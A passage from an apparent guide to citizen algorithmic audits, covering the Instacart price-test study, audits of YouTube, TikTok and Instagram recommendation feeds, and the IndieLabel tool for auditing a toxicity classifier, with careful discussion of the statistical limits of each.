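The comparison could have missed small demographic differences. As a rough guide, if 190 shoppers' totals varied as much as those in North Canton did, and half the shoppers were women, it would usually detect a gap of about 1% between men's and women's average bills. If the smaller group had only 20 members, the gap would have to be more than 1.5%. The null result is therefore decent evidence against a crude rule, such as one that put most high-income shoppers in the group with the highest prices, but weak evidence against a subtle one.

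The organisers recruited volunteers from Consumer Reports' members and social media followers and from More Perfect Union's members, and Groundwork Collaborative says the volunteers do not represent the US population. Some opened an account for the test, so Instacart had no past orders of theirs to use. Everyone also entered the store's address instead of their own, which was sensible for comparing prices but may have hidden a detail that a personalised system would use. A test of personalisation would need to vary such details one at a time.

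Instacart denies using personal, demographic or individual behavioural data to set item prices, or letting its partners do so. Gardner and Gedye (2026), two members of the research team, contrast this denial in *Same Cart Different Price* with patents held by Instacart and Eversight, which mention purchase history, age, gender and household income. Instacart said the patents use "overly broad language to preserve optionality". Companies often patent things they never build, so the patents show what Instacart considered possible but are poor evidence of what it did in September 2025. Instacart's denial covers item prices but not discounts and promotional offers, which also affect what a customer finally pays. The company acknowledged that food brands advertising on the platform may use behavioural data to decide on these.

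The economist Albrecht (2025), in *Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination*, distinguishes four reasons why people might see different prices for the same product:

- A retailer may show prices at random to learn how much demand changes with price.
- It may vary prices unpredictably so that competitors can't easily undercut it.
- It may change prices over time as supply and demand change.
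- It may charge particular customers more because they seem willing to pay more.

The same-moment design mostly rules out the third. Albrecht thinks the evidence points to the first, while the publicity assumed the fourth. He is right about the publicity, but he overstates the result when he writes that the study "found randomized A/B testing". The study found price differences that the shoppers' recorded traits did not explain, and the claim that the assignment was random comes from Instacart.

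The volunteers could have tested that claim by shopping together again a few weeks later. If each new test assigned people at random, those in the highest-price group the first time would be no more likely than anyone else to be in it the second time. If the same people kept getting the highest prices, that would cast doubt on the claim, though it could also happen if Instacart had assigned people at random once and kept them in the same groups. The study has no such repeat runs because each volunteer signed up for only one of the calls.

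### The $1,200 a year

The study's most widely repeated figure is about $1,200, the amount the price differences could cost a household of four each year. Instacart estimates on its website that grocery spending is $363 per person per month, or $17,424 a year for four people, and seven per cent of that is $1,220.

But the 7% is the average gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets. A household would pay $1,200 more over a year only if it was in the most expensive group every time it shopped and was compared with a household that was always in the cheapest. Both would also have to buy all their groceries through Instacart, from stores that ran price tests all year. The study does not show that anyone stayed in the same group for a second trip.

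In North Canton, 13% of shoppers saw the highest total, $90.47, and 21% saw $87.91. Nearly 63% saw $84.43 or $84.81, and the few who remained presumably saw $84.92, the only other total reported. The average total was therefore about 2% above the lowest, which would be roughly $350 a year. In Seattle, where few people got the lowest total, the average was at least 4% above it. If Instacart reassigned households at random every week, with North Canton's prices and the same share of households at each price, the yearly spending of two households with the same shopping list would usually differ by less than $200.

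Using the cheapest basket as the baseline is also questionable. In Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for Wheat Thins, $4.89, while 8% saw $3.99. The normal price may have been $4.89, with a few people getting a discount, or it may have been lower, with most people paying extra. The volunteers could not tell, because nobody had recorded the price before the test began. Instacart says it showed some customers prices slightly above the earlier one and others prices slightly below it. If the increases and reductions balanced out, the average household lost nothing.

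Albrecht argues that shoppers may even gain from random prices if the average stays the same, because they can buy more when the price is low. Suppose someone buys five jars of sauce at $5, six at $4 and four at $6. Compared with the usual price, a week at $4 saves them at least $5, and a week at $6 costs them only $4 extra on the jars they still buy. Even after allowing for the jar they go without, they gain slightly over the two weeks. The argument is sound for shoppers who can adjust how much they buy, but a family that needs the same amount of food every week gains nothing from the variation. The average also might not stay the same. Instacart advertised that Eversight could raise retailers' profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%, and retailers might achieve some of that by raising prices once they knew which increases shoppers would tolerate.

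Instacart called the $1,200 figure "completely wrong" and complained that the researchers had used "a single, atypical basket". They had used two shopping lists, one for each chain, but both were unusual. Both had two kinds each of breakfast flakes, saltines, oats and pasta, but no milk, bread or cheese. Such lists are useful for comparing well-known brands with store brands, but most families don't shop that way. However, Instacart was objecting to the claim that a typical family was paying $1,200 more, which its critics did not always make. The letter from Consumer Reports says that some consumers would pay that much "if this pricing is applied consistently", which is fair. Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) drops this condition and says the practice "could cost families as much as $1,200 a year".

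### The 92% who "paid more"

Slides that Gardner and Gedye presented to a United Nations working group in February 2026 list, among the main findings, that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price. The figure comes from the Seattle store alone, where 3 of the 39 shoppers had the cheapest basket. Even if the 39 had been a random sample of that store's Instacart customers, the true share with the cheapest basket could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 21%. The volunteers also stopped before the checkout, so they saw these prices but did not pay them.

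At other stores the cheapest basket was more common. About a quarter of shoppers had it in Saint Paul, and in North Canton nearly 63% had one of the two lowest totals, which were 38 cents apart. The share of shoppers who see more than the lowest total also depends heavily on the number of price groups. With five groups of equal size, that share would be 80%, even if the totals differed by a few cents.

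Instacart's statement that most customers see the standard price is compatible with the 92% figure the slides use to rebut it, because the standard price need not be the lowest. The Wheat Thins prices fit the statement quite well, since most shoppers saw the same price. The Oscar Mayer turkey prices at the same store fit it less obviously, since there were five and 23% of shoppers saw the highest.

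### Instacart ends the tests

The organisations published their findings on 9 December 2025. Consumer Reports wrote to the FTC a week later, enclosing a petition with 41,990 signatures. On 17 December, Reuters reported that the agency had sent Instacart a civil investigative demand, a formal order to provide information. Inside Retail carried the story as *FTC reportedly probing Instacart's controversial AI pricing tool*, in which one of two unnamed sources said the demand concerned Eversight. The FTC would not confirm an investigation but said it was "disturbed" by what it had read in the press.

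On 22 December, Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests immediately, so two families shopping for the same items at the same time from the same store would now see the same prices. Instacart had offered the tests to retailers since 2023 and declined to say how many customers they had affected, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Retailers can still charge different prices at different branches. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* adds that retailers and food brands can still test promotions and discounts on customers.

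Instacart ended the tests while still denying that it had used personal data. The simplest finding, that two people saw different prices for the same eggs, was apparently damaging enough to make the company stop. But the public heard this finding together with the more dramatic claims, so their effects are hard to separate. At least 12 members of Congress had also written to Instacart or the FTC within two weeks.

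The pricing inquiry is separate from a $60 million settlement that the FTC announced on 18 December, during the controversy, though some people have since confused the two. In the settled case, the FTC had accused Instacart of advertising free delivery while charging a mandatory service fee, making refunds hard to find, and enrolling people in paid memberships without their informed consent. The volunteers' screenshots played no part in that case. Instacart denied wrongdoing.

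### Regulators in 2026

On 8 January 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, wrote to Instacart about the state's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act. The act, which took effect two months earlier, requires companies to tell customers clearly when they use personal data to set prices. James objected that Instacart's disclosures were behind a link in fine print. She requested its pricing agreements with retailers and brands and, as Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters, an explanation of how it chose the customers for its experiments. That explanation could settle how customers were chosen, which the volunteers' comparison could not determine. Instacart said it believed it was complying fully with the act.

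Congress and the FTC then turned to personalised pricing in general. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Instacart, Uber, Lyft and two travel companies in March, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing in August. On 19 August, the FTC proposed a policy on companies that use personal data to set prices without disclosing it. Under the policy, a company might break the law by doing this if customers would reasonably expect the price not to depend on such data. Purely random price tests seem to fall outside the proposal, since they use no personal data.

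In October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Target and Walmart, to explain how they set prices. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, reports that each company has 45 days to respond after receiving its order. The orders are part of a market study and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The agency has not said when it will publish the results. DoorDash, another of the nine, plans to buy Instacart for about $17 billion. Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up* reports that antitrust observers expect the deal to attract significant scrutiny.

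Instacart has published pricing principles in which it promises never to use personal information to set item prices, membership prices or fees. Outsiders would struggle to verify that, but the first principle on the list is much easier to check. In it, Instacart repeats its promise that customers shopping from the same store at the same time will see the same item prices. A few friends with phones could test this in an afternoon, and a single well-documented difference would contradict it. They would need to record coupons and discounts separately from the item price, since Instacart says it will continue to personalise those.

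## Testing recommendation feeds on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram

TikTok picks a separate stream of videos, or feed, for each user, so two people who open the app side by side will nearly always see different videos. An auditor therefore has to show that two feeds differ by more than usual, or in a particular direction, whereas with Instacart it was enough to show that two shoppers saw different prices for the same eggs.

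A feed is also harder to test than a filter because its output depends on the account's history, and every test adds to that history. The teenagers who audited TikTok's filters could put the same face through a filter again under the same conditions. On the For You page, TikTok's main feed, an auditor who counts the cooking videos among 200 videos will get fewer of them afterwards if she skips them and more if she watches them. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, avoided this problem with a hidden request that fetched an account's next 200 videos without telling TikTok whether anyone had watched them. Ordinary users can't do that, but they can put two accounts through the same steps so that the counting affects both equally.

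### How much identical accounts differ

An auditor measures the background variation by running two accounts that do the same things at the same time. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, using programs to operate new TikTok accounts. Both accounts appeared to be in the United States and played every video to the end, or for two minutes if it was longer.

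Mosnar and colleagues compared the videos by their hashtags. If two videos have ten different hashtags between them and share two, their similarity is 20%. On average, the videos in one account's feed were 10% similar to those in the other's, while videos within a single feed were about 20% similar. Other pairs of accounts with matching instructions averaged 11%, but individual pairs ranged from 2% to 28%, so a single pair gives only a rough idea of the background variation.

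Suppose two accounts behave identically, but one gets 30 cooking videos out of 200 and the other gets 42. If the auditor later presses a feedback button on one account and again sees a gap of 12, that gap is no reason to think the button had an effect.

The size of a difference also depends on how the auditor measures it. When Mosnar and colleagues moved some accounts to other countries, the American feeds were about ten times as similar to each other as they were to most of the foreign feeds. The researchers then tried a looser measure, counting two videos as fully alike if they shared any hashtag. By that measure, the American accounts were 80–90% similar to each other, and most of the foreign accounts were about 65% similar to them. Location mattered either way, but an auditor who chose the measure after seeing the results could make the effect look large or modest.

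### YouTube's feedback buttons in 2022

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, ran a much larger experiment using volunteers' own accounts. Its 2022 report, *Does this button work?*, tested whether YouTube's own feedback controls stop unwanted recommendations. The 22,722 volunteers agreed to share data with Mozilla and installed RegretsReporter, a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos.

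The extension randomly assigned each participant to one of six groups, according to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*. In four groups, pressing the new button sent YouTube one of its existing signals: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history". In the control group, pressing it sent nothing. The sixth group did not see the button, so that Mozilla could test whether an easier button would lead people to give more feedback.

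The control group is the best part of the design. People who reject a video may also start watching different things, which would change their recommendations whether or not the feedback worked. The control group had rejected videos too, so random assignment makes such changes in viewing equally likely in every group. The control group also makes it possible to separate the effect of the feedback from changes over time. In all the groups, recommendations similar to a rejected video became rarer over the weeks. Someone who pressed "dislike" and checked a month later would probably have credited the button with a decline that would have happened anyway.

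Mozilla's results chapter, *Meager and inadequate*, defines a bad recommendation as one too similar to a video the participant had already rejected. It pairs each rejected video with every video YouTube later recommended to that person. If someone rejects a video casting doubt on vaccines and is then recommended a cat video, a music video and another video doubting vaccines, that makes three pairs, one of them bad.

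The volunteers installed the extension, used YouTube as usual and decided which videos to reject. Mozilla chose the question and wrote the labelling policy, and 24 research assistants from the University of Exeter labelled 44,434 pairs of videos. Nobody asked the volunteers whether they minded the later videos, so a "bad" recommendation means only a video similar to one they had rejected.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad pairs among those labelled | Bad recommendations prevented |
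| --- | --- | --- |
| None (control group) | 39% | – |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

The middle column comes from Tubefilter (2022). The last column comes from Mozilla and compares each group with the control group. For example, a fall from 39% to 22% is a reduction of about 43%.

The 39% is a share of video pairs, although Tubefilter describes it as a share of participants. These pairs were unusually risky because the researchers had mostly given their assistants pairs chosen with the help of a computer model that predicted how likely each one was to be bad. When Mozilla applied the model to all the pairs, the rate in the control group was only about 2.3%.

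Even a rate of 2.3% adds up because YouTube recommends so many videos. The study analysed about 163 million pairs for 30,314 rejected videos, or roughly 5,400 pairs each. At that rate, the average rejected video would be followed by about 120 similar recommendations over the months of the study. If "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of them, about 70 would remain. A user who saw those 70 could reasonably feel that the button had done nothing, even though it had prevented about 50.

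However, Mozilla went too far in agreeing with people who felt that the controls did "not change their recommendations at all." Its own experiment showed that the controls had an effect. "Don't recommend channel" prevented most recommendations from the rejected channel, which made up about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group and 0.1% in the group that sent this signal. Some of the remaining 0.1% may have appeared because people later watched the channel again, although Mozilla doubted that this explained all of it.

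Whether the controls are "inadequate" depends on what they are for. A YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo that the controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. Mozilla conceded that one press of a button need not suppress a whole topic. A large randomised experiment provides strong evidence of a difference between the buttons, but calling that difference too small is a judgement about how much control users should have.

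Only 6,147 of the 22,722 participants rejected any videos, averaging about five each, so each signal's figure depends on roughly 1,200 people. The data ended in June 2022, so the percentages may no longer describe how YouTube's controls work.

### TikTok's "Not Interested" button

Kaplan and colleagues tested a similar button on TikTok, using accounts operated by software instead of volunteers. They ran the Android app on simulated phones because about two-thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices and most earlier audits had used the website. They chose cooking, fitness and sports betting as their topics.

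For each topic, an account searched for videos and watched the first 25 results. It then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching those on the topic in full and skipping the others within two seconds. In the cooking run, 89 of the 200 videos were about cooking, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the figures were 89 and 3.

Kaplan and colleagues then copied the account's history to several new accounts by recording the data the app had sent to TikTok and resending it in each new account's name. In a check, the feeds of four copies were statistically indistinguishable from the original's. The copies let them try several responses to the same history at the same moment, which no real user could do.

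They first split six copies of a cooking account into three pairs and gave each pair different instructions. They then counted how many of the next 200 videos each copy received were about cooking.

| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos out of 400 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watched them | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 64 | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

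The button reduced the share of cooking videos by 84%, to about what an account with no history would see. The accounts watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so the button evidently affected recommendations more than watching did.

Pressing the button had a less consistent advantage over skipping when the researchers repeated the experiment five times for each topic. They then tested for what they call a relapse. After 200 videos of skipping or pressing the button, some accounts began watching videos on the topic again. They counted a run as a relapse if such an account then got significantly more videos on the topic than a matching account that kept rejecting them.

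| Topic | Button clearly better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after using the button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

An auditor who ran the comparison only once could therefore easily have concluded that the button was no better than skipping. The relapses are harder to interpret. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may want the feed to show more of them. But if someone trying to stop gambling watches gambling videos for one evening, the feed could bring back the videos they had worked to get rid of.

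ChatGPT judged whether each video was on the topic from the video's description, hashtags and other text. It agreed with the majority of four human labellers at least about 94% of the time, but it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so their true share was probably higher than the table shows. These mistakes are unlikely to explain the gaps between accounts, because they would affect all the accounts.

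The 84% reduction on TikTok cannot be directly compared with the 11% that Mozilla found for YouTube's "not interested" signal, because the two studies used the buttons at different rates and counted different things. The TikTok accounts pressed the button on every video the software identified as being on the topic, while Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each over several months. The 84% is what a very persistent user might achieve on TikTok, and the 11% is what ordinary users got from occasional use of YouTube's buttons.

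TikTok users have complained for years that "Not Interested" does little. Kaplan and colleagues do not dismiss these complaints, since real users are less persistent than the researchers' accounts and do many things those accounts did not, such as liking videos and following creators. Some users may never find the button, which appears only after a long press on the video or in the "Share" menu.

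### Repeating TikTok audits three years later

Findings about feeds can go out of date quickly. In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues repeated parts of earlier TikTok audits, mainly a 2022 study by Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman and a 2024 study by Karan Vombatkere and colleagues. They ran pairs of accounts that usually differed in one way, such as location, how long they watched certain videos, or whether they liked videos or followed creators. Each account went through four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart.

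| Earlier finding | Result in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Location affects the feed | Held |
| About 30–50% of videos match the user's interests | Held for topics, at about 36% |
| Following creators has the strongest effect | Did not hold: watching had the strongest |
| Watching more than 75% of a video adds little | Did not hold: watching it four times over had a strong effect |
| Identical accounts' feeds are about 35% similar | Did not hold: about 10% |

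Some of the reversals in the table may come from the audits themselves rather than from changes to TikTok. Mosnar and colleagues used TikTok's website. When they later requested the accounts' data from TikTok under EU data protection law, the records included the videos watched, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website. TikTok may never have registered many of the follows, in which case the test could not show how much following matters. The evidence that watching matters is also weak, because it rests partly on changes of one or two percentage points in how similar the feeds were.

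The new finding about watch time may correct an earlier error rather than reflect a change in TikTok. In at least one earlier study, the accounts sometimes watched videos on their chosen interests for less time than other videos, which could have hidden the effect of watch time.

In 2025 about one item in four on TikTok was an advertisement and one in 20 was a livestream, far more than in the earlier audits. The website's code layout changed several times during the project, and each change could break the program that ran the accounts. The topics were also dated, since one earlier audit had followed a sports event that was long over. TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards.

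Missing records also made the repeat harder. One earlier team had published incomplete code, the link to another team's code did not work, and neither had released the videos shown to its accounts. Without those videos, nobody can tell whether a difference in results arose because TikTok changed its recommendation software or because people posted different things. The repeat took about nine person-months. A phone test is much simpler to repeat if the testers write down their viewing rules and keep their recordings.

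### Five young testers and Instagram's Teen Accounts

In September 2024, Meta began placing American teenagers on Instagram in Teen Accounts, which restrict messages from strangers and filter out "sensitive" posts by default. In spring 2025, five members of the youth coalition Design It For Us tested these accounts with the advocacy group Accountable Tech, which described the test in *Scary Feeds*. The testers were aged 18 to 22, so that no minors would be exposed to harmful material, and each ran a new account for an invented teenager aged 14 to 17.

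Each tester got a new phone and used an Instagram account on it for up to an hour a day over two weeks. Four accounts followed popular pages about health, fitness or dieting, along with pages about hobbies. A fifth, the "control", followed only ten of the most popular accounts on Instagram, such as Lionel Messi's. The testers could like, save and comment on posts as they normally would, but could not search or follow anyone new.

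The testers filled in an online log every day, rated from 1 to 5 how Instagram had made them feel, and uploaded screenshots of anything they considered "harmful, disturbing, or obscene". The organisers deliberately left these words undefined. This let the testers report things the organisers had not anticipated, but it also means another group could watch the same videos and flag a very different number.

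The testers flagged 61 items, including 35 they considered sexual. All five accounts received sexual content, and four received content about body image or disordered eating. One video included the line "skinny is a lifestyle, not a phase". Four testers had "distressing experiences", meaning they rated at least one of the 14 days a 1 or a 2. The fifth flagged only two items and rated the days 4.64 on average.

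The control account produced 28 of the 35 sexual items. According to the log, its tester liked a couple of sexually suggestive videos and pressed "Interested" on another, after which about 80% of the feed consisted of relationship content and crude sex jokes. Accountable Tech took the 28 items as a sign that an ordinary Teen Account may often receive sexual content, but the tester's behaviour is a confounder. The test shows that Instagram could fill a supposed 16-year-old's feed with this material after very little encouragement, which is worrying, but it does not show what a teenager who ignored the first few suggestive videos would have seen.

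A Washington Post columnist then repeated the test without liking, saving or commenting on anything. Within the first ten minutes, Instagram recommended a video celebrating a man who had passed out from drinking, according to the Post's *Gen Z users and a dad tested Instagram Teen Accounts* (2025). Alcohol and nicotine products later appeared in as many as one in five videos. The test added only one account, and lingering on videos may have influenced its feed, but it shows that unsuitable recommendations could appear without any likes.

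Meta called the testers biased and some of the flagged posts "unobjectionable". It also said that the 61 flagged items were less than 0.3% of what the testers had probably seen. That would mean they saw more than 20,000 items, or about one every 12 seconds if all five used their full hour every day. This is possible, but the test can't support Meta's percentage or any other, because nobody counted the items seen and the number flagged is a poor measure of how many unsuitable ones appeared. A tester whose feed was 80% crude jokes and relationship content, for example, clearly did not flag everything.

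Accountable Tech's *Instagram Teen Accounts Recommend Body Shaming, Hateful, and Sexual Content* (2025) supports the claim that Instagram recommended sexual posts to accounts registered as belonging to teenagers. Five accounts are enough to show that this happened, and the screenshots let readers judge many of the posts for themselves. The report also quotes a co-chair of Design It For Us, who said the testers' experiences showed "a systemic problem". The problem may well have been systemic, but five accounts aren't enough to support that claim because they can't show how many teenagers were affected.

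Meta had promised that teenagers would be "even less likely" to get sensitive recommendations. Testing that promise requires comparing a teenager's account with an adult account that follows the same people and behaves in the same way. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study advertising on TikTok in Germany, pairing accounts registered to 16- and 17-year-olds with accounts registered to 20- and 21-year-olds. The accounts in each pair had the same gender, location and interest, and ran for an hour at the same time every day for ten days. In the fitness pair, ads made up about 5% of the younger account's feed and about 23% of the adult's, but in the beauty pair they made up 26% of the younger account's feed and 23% of the adult's. With only one pair per interest, the study could not measure how much two accounts of the same age would have differed.

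Safety features are often easier to test than feeds because they either work or don't. In March 2025 the whistleblower Arturo Béjar began using test accounts to check 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers, and university researchers later verified the results, according to Fairplay, a group that campaigns for children. A later study of four platforms counted 51 of 86 child safety features as failures, the Social Science Research Council reports. In one test, adult accounts on Snapchat could find and message teenagers' accounts without restriction. The researchers also counted a feature as a failure if it was buried in the settings where a child would be unlikely to find it, so the headline *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* (Duffy, 2026) is a little too simple.

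The 2025 Instagram test is already out of date, because in December 2026 Instagram began letting American teenagers opt out of its recommendation algorithm. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes this as the first part of Meta's settlement with state attorneys general over the harms of social media. Only teenagers in the United States have the option (Bell, 2026, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*). Anyone who repeats the test now needs to record the country and whether the account has opted out.

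### Real users and test accounts

| Who uses the account | What it represents well | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A volunteer, on their own account | A real history and real reasons for rejecting a video | People who don't volunteer, and what the same person would have seen after behaving differently |
| A person, on an invented account | Human reactions to whatever the feed offers | A real user's history, and consistent behaviour |
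| A program, on an invented account | One exact pattern of behaviour, repeated many times | Mixed interests, changes of mind and most social activity |

Estimating how often something happens to users requires real accounts, but the volunteers who provide them may not be typical. People who install an extension called RegretsReporter are probably more annoyed with YouTube than most users, and a browser extension can't record what they watch in the phone app. Volunteers' accounts are also poor evidence of what caused a difference between accounts unless researchers randomly assign the volunteers to groups, as Mozilla did.

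Test accounts are better for finding out what a particular action does, because two of them can have almost the same history. But the percentages they produce don't apply to ordinary users, because a person who likes cooking, football and their cousin's holiday videos gives the app much more varied information than an account that watches only cooking.

People operated the Instagram test accounts, so the accounts had some of the weaknesses of both test accounts and real users' accounts. Some testers reported that the videos eventually began to suit their own interests instead of the invented teenager's. Because the testers had been told to behave as they normally would, the accounts gradually became those of young adults. A written rule for what to watch would have prevented some of this, although the testers would then have behaved less like real users.

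### A test for two people with phones

Mara and Joel, the two friends with the invented photo app, could test TikTok's "Not Interested" button without programming. Their hypothesis is that if they press the button on every cooking video in one account and only watch the cooking videos in another, the first account will get fewer of them. Cooking is a good topic because it is harmless, common and independent of the news.

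1. **Accounts.** On the same day, each creates a new account in the phone app, with the same country, language and age group. Both use the same app version, skip the questions about interests and refuse access to their contacts.
2. **Starting history.** They agree on 25 cooking videos, and both watch all of them to the end in the same order.
3. **First stage.** Sitting together, they go through the For You page at the same time until each has seen 100 ordinary videos. They watch cooking videos once to the end and swipe past everything else within two seconds. They also swipe past advertisements and livestreams, which don't count towards the 100. They like, share and follow nothing.
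4. **Second stage.** They toss a coin to decide who will use the button, then go through another 100 videos each. Both still watch the cooking videos to the end, but one of them presses "Not Interested" after each.
5. **Recording.** Both record their screens throughout. Pausing to write notes would keep a video playing, and TikTok could treat that as interest.
6. **Labelling.** Beforehand, they define a cooking video, for example as one that shows someone preparing food or explains a recipe. Afterwards they take a screenshot of each video, including its caption, and mix up all 400. Each labels them alone, without knowing which account or stage they came from. They report how often they agreed and settle the rest before looking at the totals.

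The first stage measures the background variation, because the accounts have done the same things. Suppose the coin picks Joel, and they get these invented results:

| Stage | Mara's account | Joel's account | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both watch cooking videos | 38 of 100 | 31 of 100 | 7 |
| Joel also presses "Not Interested" | 35 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 26 |

If each video had the same 35% chance of being about cooking on either account, the gap would be 13 or less about 95% of the time. Real feeds probably vary more, since watching one cooking video can lead to several more. A gap of 26 is still good evidence that the button had an effect, but a gap of 10 would not be, even though it is larger than the gap in the first stage.

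The accounts could still differ for a reason the friends haven't noticed, such as the model of phone. They should repeat the whole test with new accounts, tossing the coin again each time. If the button did nothing, there would be at most a one in 32 chance that the account using it would get fewer cooking videos in each of five rounds. They need to decide on the number of rounds in advance and report every round, including any that TikTok interrupts by blocking an account.

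They could also check the viewing history in the app, or request their data, to confirm that TikTok recorded what they did. The report should give the date, country, phone models, app version, viewing rules and list of videos. If they repeat the test six months later and the button seems to have less effect, they should again run several rounds before concluding that TikTok has changed it. Kaplan and colleagues got different results from repeated runs of the same experiment.

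## Software that guides untrained auditors: IndieLabel, WeAudit and HAAC

The test of TikTok's "Not Interested" button would leave Mara and Joel with 400 videos to label, which is mostly routine work. Researchers have built software that takes over parts of an audit. IndieLabel (2022) predicts how one person would rate thousands of comments. WeAudit (2025) organises users who test image generators, and HAAC (2026) has AI agents suggest tests, flag failures and draft reports. An untrained auditor can examine far more material with these tools, but the findings depend partly on what the software predicted or suggested.

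### IndieLabel predicts a user's ratings

IndieLabel is a web tool for auditing Perspective API, a classifier that scores how toxic a comment is. According to Stanford HAI, publishers such as The New York Times and El País use Perspective to pick out comments for a human moderator, or to label or reject them automatically. An auditor would normally have to rate thousands of comments to find out whether Perspective treats a topic too strictly, but with IndieLabel they can start by rating about 20.

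The user rates those 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the line between toxic and nontoxic. In about 30 seconds, the software trains a model that predicts how the same user would rate a much larger set. The user then chooses a topic from a menu or defines one with a few related words, and IndieLabel charts where Perspective's scores conflict with the predicted ratings. The user can open the comments, select some to report, and add notes on why they are or aren't toxic. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

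The predictions rely on collaborative filtering, which online shops also use to guess what a customer will like from the choices of similar customers. Perspective's training data include individual ratings from many people. Lam and colleagues combine these with a new user's few ratings to predict how that user would rate the full set of comments.

In this invented example, Mara has rated three comments for toxicity, and the software has to predict her ratings of two more. Ana, Ben and Cho rated all five when the training data were collected. The raters and the classifier use the same scale, on which 5 means extremely toxic.

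| Comment | Ana | Ben | Cho | Mara | Classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A crude insult | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A sarcastic joke | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A threat made in fun | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A politely worded stereotype | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 (predicted) | 2 |
| A reclaimed slur | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 (predicted) | 4 |

Mara's ratings of the first three comments differ by a total of one point from Ana's, one from Cho's and nine from Ben's. A very simple model would ignore Ben and average the other two, predicting that Mara would rate the stereotype 4.5 and the reclaimed slur (an insult that members of the insulted group now use for themselves) 1.5. The tool would show Mara two conflicts, with the classifier too lenient towards the stereotype and too strict with the slur, even though she agreed with the classifier about every comment she read.

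IndieLabel trains a model on far more data instead of averaging two people's ratings, but it also relies on the assumption that people who have agreed so far will keep agreeing.

Lam and colleagues tried the tool with 17 people who had no technical background. The participants independently found the same sorts of problems as earlier expert audits, which had shown that Perspective gives higher toxicity scores to text that mentions race or gender, or that uses phrases associated with African American English. This is a useful check on the method, because a tool that missed known problems would probably miss unknown ones too. The participants also reported some problems that had received less attention. They found Perspective too lenient towards veiled hate that reinforces stigma, and too strict with reclaimed slurs and with discussion of sensitive subjects such as sexual assault. The study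 shows that untrained users can find such problems, but 17 people are too few to estimate how many users would agree with them.

*Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, by Lam, Pan and colleagues, describes a later public version of IndieLabel that sends users' reports to the AI Vulnerability Database, a collection run by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. Lam told Stanford HAI that the same methods could work for a social media feed or a system that rates job applicants, even without the company's cooperation. But whoever hosted the audit would first need a suitable data set, and for a feed like TikTok's, getting one is much harder than learning to use the tool.

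### When the predicted rating is wrong

Mara might have given the reclaimed slur a 4 herself, because she thinks outsiders shouldn't use the word. She and the classifier would then agree, and the tool would have reported a disagreement that doesn't exist. Her first three ratings couldn't have prevented the error, since none of them concerned a reclaimed word.

Errors like this can make up much of the list of conflicts. Suppose that a topic has 1,000 comments, that Mara truly disagrees with the classifier about 50 of them, and that the software correctly tells conflict from agreement 90% of the time. It will list 45 of the 50 real conflicts, but also 95 of the other 950 comments, so about two-thirds of the 140 comments on the list will be false alarms. The 90% is invented, but any imperfect prediction can produce many false alarms relative to real conflicts when real conflicts are rare.

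Mara can remove most of the false alarms by reading the listed comments and reporting only those where she actually disagrees with the classifier. Each remaining comment supports an existence claim. The chart is less reliable because it counts predictions, including those for comments she never opened. To claim that Perspective is too strict with a third of the comments on a topic, she should draw perhaps 50 comments on that topic at random and rate them without seeing the prediction or the classifier's score. Her estimate would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, but it would be based entirely on her own ratings.

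Predicting each person's ratings separately makes sense because people differ widely in what they find toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a randomly chosen comment toxic. However, a model can learn a group's views only if enough members of that group rated comments in the training data.

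Members of the same group can also disagree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that members of marginalised communities interpret slurs differently. Whether they reported a text as hate speech was associated with whether the slur was derogatory and whether the writer had used it about themselves. One of the IndieLabel study's main discoveries concerned reclaimed slurs, but ratings borrowed from similar people need especially careful checking on this topic.

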